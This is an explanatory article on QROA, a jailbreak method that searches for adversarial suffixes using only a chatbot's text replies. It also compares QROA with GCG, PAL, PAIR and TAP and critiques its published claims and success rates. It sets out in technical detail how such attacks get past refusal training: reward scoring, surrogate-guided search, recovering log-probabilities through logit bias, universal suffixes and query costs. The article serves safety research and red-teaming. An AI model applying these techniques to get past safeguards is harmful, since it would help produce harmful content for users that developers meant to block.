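# QROA: a jailbreak attack that finds adversarial suffixes from a model's replies alone

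## Adversarial suffixes and what an attacker can see

QROA, short for Query-Response Optimization Attack, is an automated method for making a large language model carry out requests that its developers trained it to refuse. It searches for a short string of tokens (the words and word fragments that a language model reads and writes) that makes the model answer a harmful request when added to the end of it. Jawad and Brunel (2024), in *QROA*, designed it for an attacker who can only send prompts and read replies, like an ordinary chatbot user. They present it as a tool for testing the safety of deployed models and acknowledge that others could misuse it.

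Hussein Jawad and Nicolas Brunel work at Capgemini Invent, a consultancy in Paris, and Brunel also holds a post at the engineering school ENSIIE and Paris-Saclay University. They posted the first version of the QROA paper in June 2024 and revised it in January 2025 and again in May 2025, when Yassine Chenik joined as an author. The early text describes a search for one suffix per request. The last version also covers QROA-UNV, which searches for a single suffix for many requests, and adds tests on newer commercial models such as GPT-4o-mini.

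### Refusal training and jailbreaks

A chat model is first trained to predict the next token in an enormous body of text that includes plenty of objectionable material. Developers then fine-tune it to refuse unsafe or unethical requests, a step that *A Genetic Algorithm Framework for Jailbreaking Large Language Models* (Bonin, Cusin and colleagues) calls safety alignment or refusal training. In one common form, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare candidate replies and the training makes the kind they prefer more probable, which for a harmful request is a polite refusal. *Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023) lists two further layers that developers add: a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions placed before the user's text, and guardrails that block undesired output.

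Refusal training makes a model less likely to write a harmful reply but doesn't remove its ability to write one. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes current methods as after-the-fact repair of models that can already generate harmful content. A jailbreak is an input that makes such a model carry out a request it was trained to refuse. *PAL* (Sitawarin, Mu and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes this from prompt injection, in which the attacker subverts the goals set in a particular application's prompt rather than the model creator's content rules.

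People wrote the early jailbreaks by hand. The best known, "Do Anything Now", asks ChatGPT to take on another character. Others appeal to emotion or make the request in a language that safety training covered poorly. All of these rely on the meaning of the prompt. Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, call them prompt-level jailbreaks and contrast them with token-level ones, where an algorithm chooses the input token by token.

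Adversarial suffixes are a token-level attack. The attacker leaves the harmful request unchanged and appends a string that usually reads as gibberish. An algorithm finds the string by trial and measurement, so the attacker doesn't need a theory of why it works. But a perplexity filter, which rejects prompts that a language model rates as very improbable, can detect the gibberish.

Nearly every suffix the algorithm tries will fail, so it has to measure how close each failure came to working. How it can do that depends on what the attacker can see of the target model.

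### Weights and gradients

An attacker with white-box access has the model's weights and can compute any internal quantity. Zou and colleagues' attack, GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient), uses this access in two ways.

It begins by fixing the opening of the reply it wants, an affirmation that repeats the request, along the lines of "Sure, here is how to...". Write $x$ for the whole input, suffix included, and $y^*$ for that target opening. The loss is

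$$L(x) = -\log p(y^* \mid x),$$

where $p$ multiplies together the probability of each target token given everything before it. A falling loss means that the suffix is improving, even while the model would still refuse. The attack specifies only the opening because a harmful answer could take many forms, and because a model that has begun by agreeing tends to carry on. Repeating the request in the opening matters too. If the target were just "Sure", the search could settle on a suffix that tells the model to forget the question and tell a joke.

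GCG uses gradients to decide which suffixes to try. A 20-token suffix drawn from a vocabulary of 32,000 (the size of Llama 2's) allows 640,000 single-token swaps, far too many to test at every step. The gradient of the loss gives a quick linear estimate of how much each swap would help, and GCG uses these estimates to shortlist the most promising tokens for each position. Because the estimates are rough, it then runs the model on a random batch of swaps from the shortlist to get their exact losses, keeps the best swap and repeats. This takes a lot of computation. When Chao and colleagues ran GCG for comparison, 500 steps with 512 candidates each came to about 256,000 evaluations per request.

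An attacker who sees only text can use neither the gradient nor the fixed target opening. Computing the gradient requires the model's weights. The target opening is little help because the loss registers changes in the probability of unlikely replies, while sampling mostly produces likely ones. Suppose a change of suffix raises the probability of the target opening from one in a billion to one in a thousand. The loss falls from about 20.7 to 6.9, a large improvement, but someone reading the replies would see a refusal before the change and, 999 times in 1,000, something other than the target opening after it.

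An attacker can get around this by searching on a different model from the target. Zou and colleagues optimized suffixes on open models and then tried them on commercial ones. The suffixes often worked on OpenAI's GPT models but rarely on Claude. The success on GPT models may be because Vicuna, one of the open models, was trained on ChatGPT's outputs. The attacker gets no feedback from the target during such a search and depends on the two models being similar.

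### Token probabilities

Some commercial programming interfaces (APIs) return text along with each token's log-probability, the logarithm of the probability the model gave it. According to Sitawarin and colleagues, in early 2024 Cohere's API returned full log-probabilities, OpenAI's chat API returned them for the five most likely tokens, and Anthropic's returned none.

An attacker who can see log-probabilities can still compute GCG's loss and use it to measure progress, but can't compute the gradient. PAL, the attack from Sitawarin and colleagues, instead takes gradients from a proxy, an open model that stands in for the target. It uses the proxy's gradients to find candidate token swaps and the proxy's loss to narrow them down, then queries the target to get the true loss for the few that remain. The attacker can also fine-tune the proxy on the target's replies to make it more like the target.

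There was an obstacle in OpenAI's case, since "Sure" is seldom among the five likeliest tokens when a model is about to refuse. PAL relied on a setting called logit bias, which lets a user add a constant $b$ to a token's raw score. The gap between two tokens' log-probabilities equals the gap between their raw scores, so the bias widens it by exactly $b$, and a subtraction recovers the hidden value:

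$$\log p_y = \log p_1 + (\log p'_y - \log p'_1) - b.$$

Here $y$ is the token of interest, 1 is the most likely token without the bias, and primes mark the biased query. This takes two queries per token. With a typical target of 18 tokens and 32 candidates per step, a query budget of 25,000 would run out after 21 steps, so PAL drops a candidate as soon as the model produces a wrong token.

Hayase, Borevkovic and colleagues (2024) built a related attack, GCQ (Greedy Coordinate Query), around the same time in *Query-Based Adversarial Prompt Generation*. GCQ keeps a pool of the best suffixes found so far, changes one token at a time in the best of them, filters the variants with a proxy model, and queries the target model to get the loss of those that remain. It aims to make the model output one exact harmful string, which is harder than an ordinary jailbreak. The paper also describes a version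 without a proxy, which tries a single swap in each position and then concentrates its remaining attempts on the position where the loss fell furthest.

Such attacks depend on what a provider reveals. Hayase and colleagues report that OpenAI stopped returning log-probabilities for prompt tokens around September 2023, and in March 2024 stopped logit bias from affecting the top tokens it returned. As of May 2024 an attacker could still infer log-probabilities by binary search, though doing so cost much more.

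### Text replies alone

An attacker with query-only access can send prompts and read the replies, but can't see the model's weights, gradients or token probabilities. The attacker therefore has to measure progress from the wording of the replies.

Lapid, Langberg and Sipper (2023), in *Open Sesame! Universal Black Box Jailbreaking of Large Language Models*, score each suffix by how close the model's reply is in meaning to a target text ("Sure, here is a..."). They pass both texts through an embedder, a separate network that turns text into a vector, and compute the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. A higher cosine means a better suffix. Unlike a test for an exact match, this gives every reply a graded score, including refusals. The search uses a genetic algorithm, which starts from a population of random token strings, tests each on a random sample of harmful requests, swaps segments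 between the better ones, mutates some tokens, and carries the top fifth over unchanged. It produces one universal suffix.

QROA judges suffixes with a reward model, a classifier that scores each reply from 0 to 1 for harmful compliance. A higher average score means a better suffix. *Black-box Optimization of LLM Outputs by Asking for Directions* (2025) instead uses the target model's own judgment. The attacker asks the model to compare two inputs and continues from the one it selects. Asking for a numerical rating worked less well, partly because models often refuse to rate a jailbreak prompt.

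Two widely used attacks also need only the target's replies, but they don't search for suffixes. In PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement), from Chao and colleagues, an attacker language model receives the objective and writes a readable prompt, which might use role-play or appeal to logic or authority. A judge decides whether the target's reply counts as a jailbreak. If it doesn't, the attacker model receives the prompt, reply and verdict and tries again. TAP (Tree of Attacks with Pruning), from Mehrotra and colleagues, extends PAIR's single chain of attempts to a tree. At each step, the attacker model writes several variants, an evaluator model discards the unpromising ones before they reach the target, and the highest-scoring of the rest become the starting points for the next round.

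PAIR and TAP can find only prompts that their attacker model would write. Jawad and Brunel count this as a weakness, along with the need to run an extra model. QROA can find any string of tokens, but it lacks the attacker model's knowledge of what tends to persuade, so it has a much larger query budget. Its default is 25,000 queries per request, compared with at most 90 for PAIR in its standard setting.

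### Was QROA the first?

Jawad and Brunel state that, to their knowledge, QROA is "the first black-box jailbreak attack based on adversarial suffix optimization". Sitawarin and colleagues had already called PAL the first optimization-based attack in a "black-box query-only setting", and before that, Lapid and colleagues had claimed theirs was the first automated universal black-box jailbreak.

QROA's claim to be first is hard to judge partly because researchers use "black-box" for anything short of full access. *TROPT* (2026), a software framework that collects such attacks, applies the label to GCQ and even to BEAST, which draws its tokens from the target's own next-token distribution. In that sense of the word, the claim is false, because PAL and GCQ both appeared in February 2024, before QROA. A fairer reading is that the claim concerns query-only access, since the QROA paper stresses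 that the attack needs no logits (the raw scores behind token probabilities). PAL and GCQ then no longer count against it, and whether it holds depends on the attack by Lapid and colleagues, whose paper had been public for nine months when QROA appeared.

Jawad and Brunel describe Lapid and colleagues' attack as a method that relies on cosine similarity, but group it with PAL among attacks that "still require access to the logits or other internal data". This contradicts the paper, in which Lapid and colleagues limit the attacker to the target's textual outputs. They write that "we cannot access a model's confidence scores" and give this as their reason for using embeddings. The attacker runs the embedder as a separate model, so nothing in the score comes from inside the target. The misreading may come from the paper's method section, which first sets out a GCG-style loss that needs probabilities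 and only afterwards replaces it. A later version of the paper labels that formula "white-box".

Other researchers have classified Lapid and colleagues' attack inconsistently. *All in How You Ask for It* (2024) treats it as a black-box counterpart of GCG. Mehrotra and colleagues classify it as white-box, a category they define by knowledge such as the target's weights and tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens. The attack doesn't use the weights. It does assemble its suffixes from a token vocabulary, but so does QROA, so the tokenizer criterion can't make one attack white-box and the other black-box.

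A better objection to Lapid and colleagues' result concerns the instructions they gave the target. They told it to open with "Sure, here is a..." if it knew the answer and with a refusal otherwise. They told Sitawarin and colleagues that the Llama 2 experiments used a custom system message, which made an affirmative reply more likely, and that the code was proprietary and unreleased. An attacker typing into someone else's chatbot can't rewrite its system message. Jawad and Brunel kept the standard system messages, so their test is closer to the situation they describe, and QROA may well be the first query-only suffix search shown to work under that condition. This claim is narrower than Jawad and Brunel's and rests on a different argument.

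QROA's claim to be first is therefore wrong as published. It differs from the earlier attack in how it scores replies and searches for suffixes. It scores replies with a classifier trained to recognize harmful answers, instead of by their resemblance to one stock opening. To guide the search, it trains a small surrogate model during the attack to predict which suffixes are worth a query.

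## How QROA searches for a suffix

### The average reward

A chatbot usually samples its replies at random from the likely ones, so the same prompt can get a refusal the first time and an answer the second. QROA therefore scores a suffix by its average result. Let $I$ be the harmful request, $x$ the suffix alone, $G$ the target model and $f$ the reward model, whose scores run from 0 to 1. Jawad and Brunel define the objective as

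$$S(x, I) = \mathbb{E}_{t \sim G(I + x)}\,[f(I, t)],$$

where $t$ is a reply that the target writes when it receives the request followed by the suffix. The search looks for the $x$ with the largest $S$. If $f$ returned only 0 or 1, $S$ would be the probability that the suffix works on a single try.

The attacker can't compute $S$ exactly, because $S$ depends on the probability of every possible reply, so they have to estimate it by sending the prompt several times and averaging the scores. A single try is weak evidence, because a suffix that works one time in five will usually fail on it. Even after 30 tries, the estimate for such a suffix is typically off by about 0.07.

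GCG's target opening fits into the same formula. If $f$ returned 1 when the reply began with the target text and 0 otherwise, $S$ would be the probability of that text. QROA's reward model scores more than the opening. If accurate, it would give a low score to a reply that begins "Sure, here is how to..." and then turns into a refusal, which meets GCG's objective. It would give a high score to a harmful answer that starts with other words, which GCG's objective ignores. In the first version's experiments, the target could write at most 70 tokens, perhaps 50 words, so the score for any long answer still depended on its beginning.

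### The reward model

Jawad and Brunel considered several ways to build $f$. A sentiment classifier might work because refusals tend to sound negative. A textual entailment model could check whether the reply fits the request. They chose a harm classifier from Xu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Study of Jailbreak Attack versus Defense for Large Language Models*. The classifier is a version of RoBERTa, a language model built for reading and classifying text.

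Xu and colleagues collected 199,427 replies while testing attacks and defences on Vicuna, Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 Turbo, too many to read. They labelled a random 1,068 by hand, according to whether each reply addressed the question and gave a malicious answer. They then used these labels to refine a RoBERTa classifier that other researchers had trained for the same purpose. They report that the refined classifier was 92% accurate, compared with 90.1% before refining, 87.4% for GPT-4 and 78% for a simple list of refusal phrases.

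The 92% figure may be too high for new replies. Xu and colleagues don't describe holding out any of the 1,068 labelled replies for testing. In a sample of that size, the gain from refining is only about 20 replies. The replies came from three models, so the figure doesn't show how well the classifier works on replies from Falcon or Mistral, which Jawad and Brunel also attacked.

Accuracy also combines two kinds of error that affect the search differently. If the classifier misses a harmful reply, QROA may overlook a good suffix, but it can find others. If the classifier flags a harmless reply as harmful, this false positive can steer the search toward similar replies. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) reports false positives separately from accuracy because they directly inflate an attack's measured success. They can be common even in a classifier built to judge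 jailbreaks. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compared the classifier from HarmBench, a widely used jailbreak benchmark, with the majority verdict of three human annotators on 596 replies. The classifier caught 97% of the harmful replies, but about one in six of the replies it flagged was harmless.

An attack that makes many attempts has many chances to hit such an error. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) examined a best-of-N attack, which keeps sampling until a judge model flags a reply as harmful. In one comparison, this attack had the highest raw success rate but the lowest after correction for the judge's false positives. QROA averages over repeated tries, which reduces the effect of a one-off misreading. Averaging doesn't help if a suffix reliably produces harmless replies that the classifier misreads. None of these three papers tested the RoBERTa classifier that QROA uses,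 so its false-positive rate in a search remains unknown.

Jawad and Brunel also tried entailment as the reward. For each request, they wrote a target text beginning "Sure, here's a..." and used BART, another language model, to score how strongly the reply implied it. This brings back a fixed target, though the reply only has to match its meaning. In the third version, the success rate on Vicuna was 84% with the harm classifier and 67% with entailment. Both figures are ASR@20%, the share of requests whose best suffix works in at least 20% of repeated trials. In the first version, the rates were 73.3% and 63%.

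The gap reported in the third version is probably too wide. The comparison gives both figures for a budget of 25,000 queries, but in the same version's main results, the search using the harm classifier reaches 78% at 25,000 queries and 84% only at 30,000. The paper also usually uses the RoBERTa classifier to decide which attacks count as successful. If that classifier judged this comparison too, the search that used it as a reward had an advantage. The harm classifier may still be the better reward, but this experiment doesn't show by how much.

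### A bandit with too many arms

*Towards Universal and Black-Box Query-Response Only Attack on LLMs with QROA* (Jawad, Chenik and Brunel, 2024, third version) frames the search as a multi-armed bandit problem. The name comes from slot machines. A gambler faces a row of them, each with an unknown average payout, and has a limited number of pulls. The gambler must choose between pulling the arm that has paid best so far and trying another that might pay better. In QROA, each suffix is an arm, each query is a pull, and the reward model's score is the payout.

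A suffix of 10 tokens with 10,000 choices for each gives $10{,}000^{10} = 10^{40}$ arms. Textbook bandit methods begin by trying every arm at least once, which QROA can't do with 25,000 queries. It can succeed only if suffixes that share tokens tend to have similar rewards, so that the results from the few it tries help predict the rest.

The surrogate model predicts each suffix's average reward. In the first version, it looks up each token in a fixed table of vectors taken from GPT-2, an older open language model, so that related tokens start out with similar representations. The attack trains only the few layers on top, which have about 70,000 adjustable numbers in total. Unlike PAL's proxy, the surrogate produces a single number instead of text, and it learns about the target only from the queries already made.

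The surrogate runs on the attacker's own computer, so its predictions don't count against the query budget. Each request needs its own surrogate, because a suffix that works on one request may fail on another. Jawad and Brunel list a surrogate that carries over between requests as future work.

### One round of the search

Each round starts with a parent, the highest-ranked suffix tried so far. In the first two versions, QROA picks one position in it at random and forms every variant that differs from the parent only at that position. The surrogate predicts a reward for each variant. QROA then sends the request to the target with each of the top-ranked variants, and once more with the parent. The reward model scores the replies, and a memory stores each suffix with its running average score and the number of times it has been sent to the target. At the end of the round, the surrogate trains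 on a random sample from this memory.

QROA draws up its shortlist with the surrogate, whereas GCG uses gradients. The paper's first version gives 100 as an example of the shortlist's length. At that length, 25,000 queries allow about 250 rounds, or about 25 attempts at each position of a 10-token suffix.

The surrogate's early rankings are close to random because it has had almost no training data. They improve only if the rewards vary. When the target refuses every variant in nearly the same words, all the scores are near zero, so the surrogate learns to predict zero everywhere and its shortlist is no better than a random draw. Jawad and Brunel had this problem with Llama 2, which kept answering that it could not fulfil the request.

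The third version changes each position with probability one half. A 10-token suffix then changes in five places on average, and only about 1% of variants differ from the parent in exactly one. Larger changes may help the search move past a parent that no single swap improves. But a variant that keeps only half of its parent's tokens is less likely to share its parent's success, so the search depends more on the surrogate. The change also makes the search less like greedy coordinate descent, which adjusts one position at a time and which the first version names as an inspiration.

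### How lucky suffixes lose their place

Most variants get only one query, and one success is weak evidence that a variant works well. If 100 variants each work one time in 20, about five will succeed on their only try and show a perfect average. A search that chose the variant by highest average alone would build on one of those five.

QROA ranks suffixes by an upper confidence bound, a standard rule for bandit problems:

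$$\hat S(x, I) + c\,\sqrt{\frac{\log N}{n(x) + 1}}.$$

Here $\hat S$ is the suffix's average score so far, $n(x)$ is the number of times the target has received it, $N$ is the total number of queries and $c$ is a constant the attacker chooses. The second term is a bonus for uncertainty. It is large for a suffix with few tries, whose true average could be much higher than its average so far, and shrinks as the tries accumulate. A larger $c$ makes the search return more often to suffixes with few tries.

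QROA reduces the problem of luck by querying the parent again in every round. The bonus alone makes the problem slightly worse, because it favours the suffix with a single try. For example, with $c = 0.1$ and after 10,000 queries, suffix A, which succeeded on its only try, has a bound of $1 + 0.21 = 1.21$. Suffix B, which succeeded in 8 of 20 tries, has a bound of $0.40 + 0.07 = 0.47$, so A becomes the parent. If A really works one time in 20, it will probably fail its next three tries. Its bound would then fall to 0.68, 0.49 and 0.39, and B would replace it as the parent.

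In this example, A's lucky reply led the search to test variants of a poor parent for three rounds. At 100 variants a round, that took about 300 queries, though the surrogate can still learn from their scores.

The same rule explains why a good suffix can remain the parent. If B becomes the parent and keeps working in 40% of tries, its average barely changes while its bonus shrinks, and a variant replaces it only if that variant has a higher bound. Any new suffix with one success also gets a turn, but if that success was luck, further tries soon lower its average and another suffix replaces it.

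### The "deep Q-learning" label

In the first version of their paper, Jawad and Brunel present QROA as reinforcement learning and say that it uses a Q-learning algorithm. On their code page, they describe its techniques more cautiously, and better, as "inspired by" deep Q-learning.

Q-learning is a method for sequences of decisions. An agent in state $s$ (a position in a game, for example) takes action $a$, receives a reward $r$ and arrives in a new state $s'$. The method estimates $Q(s, a)$, the total reward to expect from that action onwards, by moving the estimate towards

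$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a').$$

The second term is the estimated value of the best action in the next state, discounted by a factor $\gamma$. It lets a reward at the end of a game count towards the moves that led to it. In deep Q-learning, a neural network computes $Q$.

QROA has no states, as Jawad and Brunel themselves point out. Every query is a fresh conversation, and sending one suffix doesn't change what the next one will do. Without a next state the second term disappears, leaving only the reward. The surrogate $m$ then learns by minimizing the squared error

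$$\left(\hat S(x, I) - m(x)\right)^2$$

over suffixes drawn from memory. That is ordinary regression on average rewards. What QROA does take from deep Q-learning is the replay memory, a store of past results from which the network trains in random order so that it doesn't fit only the latest ones. The third version's description of the search as a bandit problem is more accurate, since a bandit is exactly a reinforcement-learning problem without changing states.

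### The final check

Whenever the parent's running average is high enough, with a threshold of 0.2 in the first version, QROA adds it to a list of candidates. Some of them will be there by luck, since a search through thousands of suffixes turns up many flattering averages. QROA therefore tests each candidate afresh. It sends the request with the suffix 30 times, takes the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the scores, and computes

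$$z = \frac{\mu - 0.2}{\sigma / \sqrt{30}}.$$

This is a z-test, which measures how far the observed mean lies above 0.2 in units of the error expected from 30 tries. The candidate with the highest $z$ becomes the best suffix for the request.

Suppose a suffix succeeds in 12 of its 30 trials and each score is either 0 or 1. The mean is 0.4 and the standard deviation is about 0.49, so $z$ is about 2.2 when the mean is tested against 0.2. If the true average were 0.2, the probability of a result at least this high would be about 0.013. This is the one-sided p-value, the area under the normal curve above 2.2. It is below the usual 5% level, so the suffix passes.

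Jawad and Brunel's pseudocode would reject this suffix. It takes the area below $z$, about 0.987 here, and accepts a suffix only if that area is small. It would therefore reject every good suffix and keep those that score clearly under 0.2. This is probably an error in the write-up, because choosing the suffix with the highest $z$ as the best makes sense only if the test uses the area above $z$, and a search that kept its worst candidates could hardly have produced the reported success rates.

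With the right tail, the check is fairly strict for a single suffix. At the 5% level, it takes at least 11 successes in 30 trials, or about 37%, to establish that a suffix works more than 20% of the time. The check gives weaker protection when the list is long. A suffix whose true rate is exactly 20% has about a 2.6% chance of reaching 11 successes, so two or three of 100 such candidates would be expected to pass. Picking the highest $z$ would then select a suffix that passed by chance. A separate set of trials on the chosen suffix would give a fairer estimate of how often it works.

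### QROA-UNV: one suffix for many requests

The basic search starts again for every request. QROA-UNV instead replaces the reward on one request with the average over a training set of 20:

$$S_{\text{UNV}}(x) = \frac{1}{20} \sum_{j=1}^{20} S(x, I_j).$$

The rest of the method can stay the same, except that the surrogate now predicts this average. The search needs more queries per suffix, since trying a suffix once on every training request takes 20. After the search, the attacker can add the resulting suffix to a new request and send it once. Jawad and colleagues describe the aim as "one-query jailbreaks across a wide range of instructions".

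Zou and colleagues also built a universal version of GCG, which starts with one request and adds the next when the suffix succeeds on all the current ones. QROA-UNV's average doesn't require a suffix to succeed on every request. A suffix that always works on five of the 20 requests and never on the other 15 scores 0.25, the same as one that works a quarter of the time on every request. The average also doesn't directly measure success on requests outside the training set, which need a separate test.

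### QROA+: starting from earlier successes

QROA+ handles targets such as Llama 2, where a random start gives the surrogate nothing to learn from. It assumes that a suffix that worked on one request is more likely than a random string to work on another. Before the search begins, QROA+ tries a set of previously successful suffixes on the new request, one at a time, and stores their scores in memory. These suffixes can then serve as parents from the first round. Even if none works well on the new request, their scores may differ enough for the surrogate to learn from them.

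The first version used 10 previously successful suffixes in its attack on Llama 2. It also lengthened the suffix from 10 tokens to 20 and replaced the GPT-2 vectors with ones from Vicuna, a model fine-tuned from Llama 2. Choosing vectors from a related model requires some knowledge of the target, which an ordinary chatbot user may lack.

The query budget for a new request doesn't include the work of finding the starting suffixes. According to Jawad and Brunel, those for Llama 2 came from QROA itself or from two other optimization attacks, GCG and PAL. An attacker who starts from GCG's suffixes only queries the target during the new search, but GCG needed white-box access to some model to produce them. A demonstration that query-only access is enough against a target like Llama 2 would have to use starting suffixes that QROA found itself.

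## What the reported success rates measure

### What ASR@20% counts

In the third version of the paper, Jawad and colleagues use ASR@20% as their main measure. They send each request with its best suffix 30 times, and the harm classifier decides which replies are successes. ASR@20% is the share of requests that get at least six successful replies, or 20%.

With an ASR@20% of 84%, the share of single queries that succeed could be anywhere from about 17% to about 87%. It would be about 17% (0.84 × 0.2) if the suffixes for those 84% of requests each worked exactly one time in five and the rest never worked. It would be about 87% if the suffixes for those 84% always worked and the rest fell just short of the 20% threshold.

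Results at more than one threshold narrow the range. Write $\text{ASR}(\alpha)$ for the share of requests whose suffix works in at least a fraction $\alpha$ of trials. The average success rate of a single query is then the area under that curve:

$$\bar p = \int_0^1 \text{ASR}(\alpha)\,d\alpha.$$

In the second version, the rate for Vicuna at 25,000 queries falls from 80% at the 10% threshold to 52.3% at the 60% threshold. The rate can only fall as the threshold rises, so these two values put $\bar p$ between about 34% and 71%. For just over half the requests, the best suffix worked in at least 60% of trials, well above the 20% threshold.

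A low threshold is reasonable because an attacker who gets a refusal can send the same prompt again. A suffix that works one time in five has an 89% chance of working at least once in ten tries, and ten more queries add little to a search that has already used 25,000. But ASR@20% does not measure how often a model complies with a prompt sent only once.

Thirty trials can also put a suffix on the wrong side of the threshold if its true success rate is close to it. A suffix with a true success rate of 15% has about a 29% chance of reaching six successes, and one with a true rate of 25% has about a 20% chance of getting fewer than six. These errors partly cancel over a set of requests.

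### Results by model

Jawad and colleagues drew 50 requests from AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful instructions that Zou and colleagues published with GCG. With a budget of 30,000 queries per request, the basic search gave these results:

| Target model | ASR@20% |
|---|---|
| Falcon | 92% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 92% |
| Vicuna | 84% |
| Qwen2.5 | 74% |
| GPT-4o mini | 44% |
| Llama 2 | 24% |

In its abstract, QROA reports success rates "exceeding 80%" on models including Vicuna, Llama 2, Mistral-Large, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The success rate exceeds 80% on three of the six models in the table, and the abstract names only two of those three, Vicuna and GPT-3.5 Turbo. Mistral-Large appears in none of the results tables. The paper's first version reported 98% for a different Mistral model, the 7-billion-parameter Mistral-Instruct.

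Each of the 50 requests counts for two percentage points, and the margins of error are wide. The 95% confidence interval is about 71% to 92% for Vicuna's 84%, and about 31% to 58% for GPT-4o mini's 44%. The order of the top three models could easily be due to chance, but the drop from them to GPT-4o mini and Llama 2 is too large to be explained that way.

QROA-UNV, which looks for one suffix that works on many requests, succeeded on 92% of unseen requests for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 68% for GPT-4 Turbo and 25% for Llama 2. The basic search, which finds a separate suffix for each request, had similar success rates on GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2. If the two kinds of test are comparable, tailoring a suffix to each request was mostly unnecessary on these two models, and an attacker could run one long search and reuse the suffix.

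A readable prompt can be reused in the same way. *TurboFuzzLLM* (2025) describes an attack that learns prompt templates by repeatedly modifying existing ones. Its best single template succeeded on 91% of 100 unseen questions with GPT-3.5 Turbo and 82% with GPT-4 Turbo. These rates match QROA-UNV's on the first model and exceed them on the second, though the questions came from a different benchmark.

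### The 82% on Llama 2

A second, much higher success rate for Llama 2 is 82%, compared with 56% for GCG and 48% for PAL. This result is for QROA+, which Jawad and colleagues started from suffixes that GCG had found with white-box access. An attacker with query-only access and no starting suffixes should expect a rate closer to 24%.

The starting suffixes also make GCG's 56% the wrong benchmark, because that figure is for GCG working on each request separately. Sitawarin and colleagues point out that GCG's rate on Llama 2 rises to 88% when it optimizes one suffix over many requests together. QROA+ also carries suffixes from one request to another, so the 88% is the closer comparison, and it is higher than QROA+'s 82%. Measuring how much the QROA+ search adds would require trying GCG's suffixes on the new requests without any further search.

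The figures for GCG and PAL almost certainly come from the PAL paper. In the first version, Jawad and Brunel list GCG at 56% on Llama 2 and 86% on Vicuna, and PAL at 48% on Llama 2. Sitawarin and colleagues report the same three numbers. Jawad and Brunel label them ASR@20% at 25,000 queries and describe the comparison as one "under the same experimental conditions", but the original conditions were different:

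- **GCG's 56% and 86%** are the shares of requests for which the model repeated the target opening word for word, after 500 steps of search, which can take about ten times the stated budget.
- **PAL's 48%** is the share for which two human readers agreed that at least one reply was clearly harmful, within 25,000 queries.

Both tests used temperature 0, at which the model always outputs the most likely next token. Jawad and Brunel sampled at temperature 0.9, which lets replies vary.

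The word-for-word test probably makes GCG look weaker than it is, because a model can give a harmful answer without repeating the target. PAL's success rate on Llama 2 was 38% by that test and 48% by human judgment. On the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, the gap was wider, at 28% versus 78%. By contrast, PAL's 48% might be lower if measured by ASR@20%, because one harmful reply was enough to count as a success.

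The comparison also leaves out a stronger version of GCG from the same paper. Sitawarin and colleagues raised GCG's success rate on Llama 2 from 56% to 80% in the same 500 steps, mostly by correcting a formatting detail in the target opening, and to 94% in 1,000 steps. They also tested a simple attack that picks token swaps at random and keeps those that lower the loss. It jailbroke Llama 2 on 26% of requests using log-probabilities and 25,000 queries, close to the 24% that QROA's basic search reached without log-probabilities. Nearly matching that rate from text alone is an achievement, but it doesn't support a claim that QROA beats white-box attacks.

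### Queries and money

PAIR and TAP, which use a second language model to write readable prompts, are fairer comparisons for QROA because they too need only the target's replies. On the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, Jawad and colleagues report that QROA succeeded on 57% of requests with about 3,600 queries, at a cost of $0.43. They report that TAP succeeded on 78% with 23 queries, at a cost of $1.34.

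QROA therefore needed more than 150 times as many queries as TAP but cost a third as much. Each QROA query is a short prompt with a short reply and costs about a hundredth of a cent. A TAP attacker also pays for the model that writes the prompts and the one that judges the replies. An attacker paying by the token might prefer QROA, but one whose chatbot account allows only a few dozen messages a day could finish a TAP attack in an afternoon and would need months for QROA.

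TAP's $1.34 also matches a figure in the PAL paper, which estimates the average cost up to the first successful jailbreak at January 2024 prices. In the same table, PAL succeeds on 84% of requests for $0.40, a higher success rate and a lower cost than QROA's. PAL does better because it uses log-probabilities, so the gap gives a rough idea of what an attacker loses by seeing only text.

The ranking of QROA, TAP and PAIR varies between tests. On requests from HarmBench, QROA had a higher success rate than TAP or PAIR. TAP's and PAIR's own scores also vary. *FlipAttack* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2024) reports success rates of 59.7% for PAIR and 60.5% for TAP on GPT-3.5 Turbo, using all 520 AdvBench requests. That score for TAP is well below 78% and only slightly above QROA's 57%, though the model version and the judge may account for some of the difference.

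### Fifteen borrowed baselines

The largest comparison in the third version of the QROA paper covers QROA and 15 other attacks. The other attacks' results come from the FlipAttack paper, and the order of the rows identifies each attack. Jawad and colleagues ran QROA at temperature 0 for this comparison and claim a place in the top three. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, QROA scores 84%. CodeChameleon, which hides the request in a coding task, and ReNeLLM, which rewrites the request and nests it in another task, both score 92%. AutoDAN, which evolves readable prompts with a genetic algorithm, scores 86%. QROA therefore ranks fourth, or third if the two attacks on 92% share a single place.

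The table omits FlipAttack, which disguises a request by reversing its text and was the best attack on average in the paper that supplied the baselines. On the full 520 requests, Liu and colleagues report success rates of 88.7% on GPT-3.5 Turbo, 94.0% on GPT-4 Turbo and 61.9% on GPT-4o mini, each with a single query. Including FlipAttack would probably move QROA down one more place on GPT-3.5 Turbo. The single-query count slightly understates the queries FlipAttack needs, because Liu and colleagues used different prompt variants for different models, and finding the best variant also takes queries.

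A rank based on 50 requests is fragile in any case. CodeChameleon's 92% becomes 84.6% on the full set, and AutoDAN's 86% becomes 81.7%.

The attacks also had different access to the target. Liu and colleagues ran GCG and AutoDAN on Llama 2 and then tried the resulting prompts on the commercial models, so GCG's 42.9% on GPT-3.5 Turbo and 2.5% on GPT-4o mini measure how well its suffixes transfer. QROA searched on the target itself, with thousands of queries, so it should beat a transferred suffix. Its 44% on GPT-4o mini suggests that it does, by a wide margin. For an attacker who can't see the weights, the GPT-4o mini result is more relevant than the one on Llama 2.

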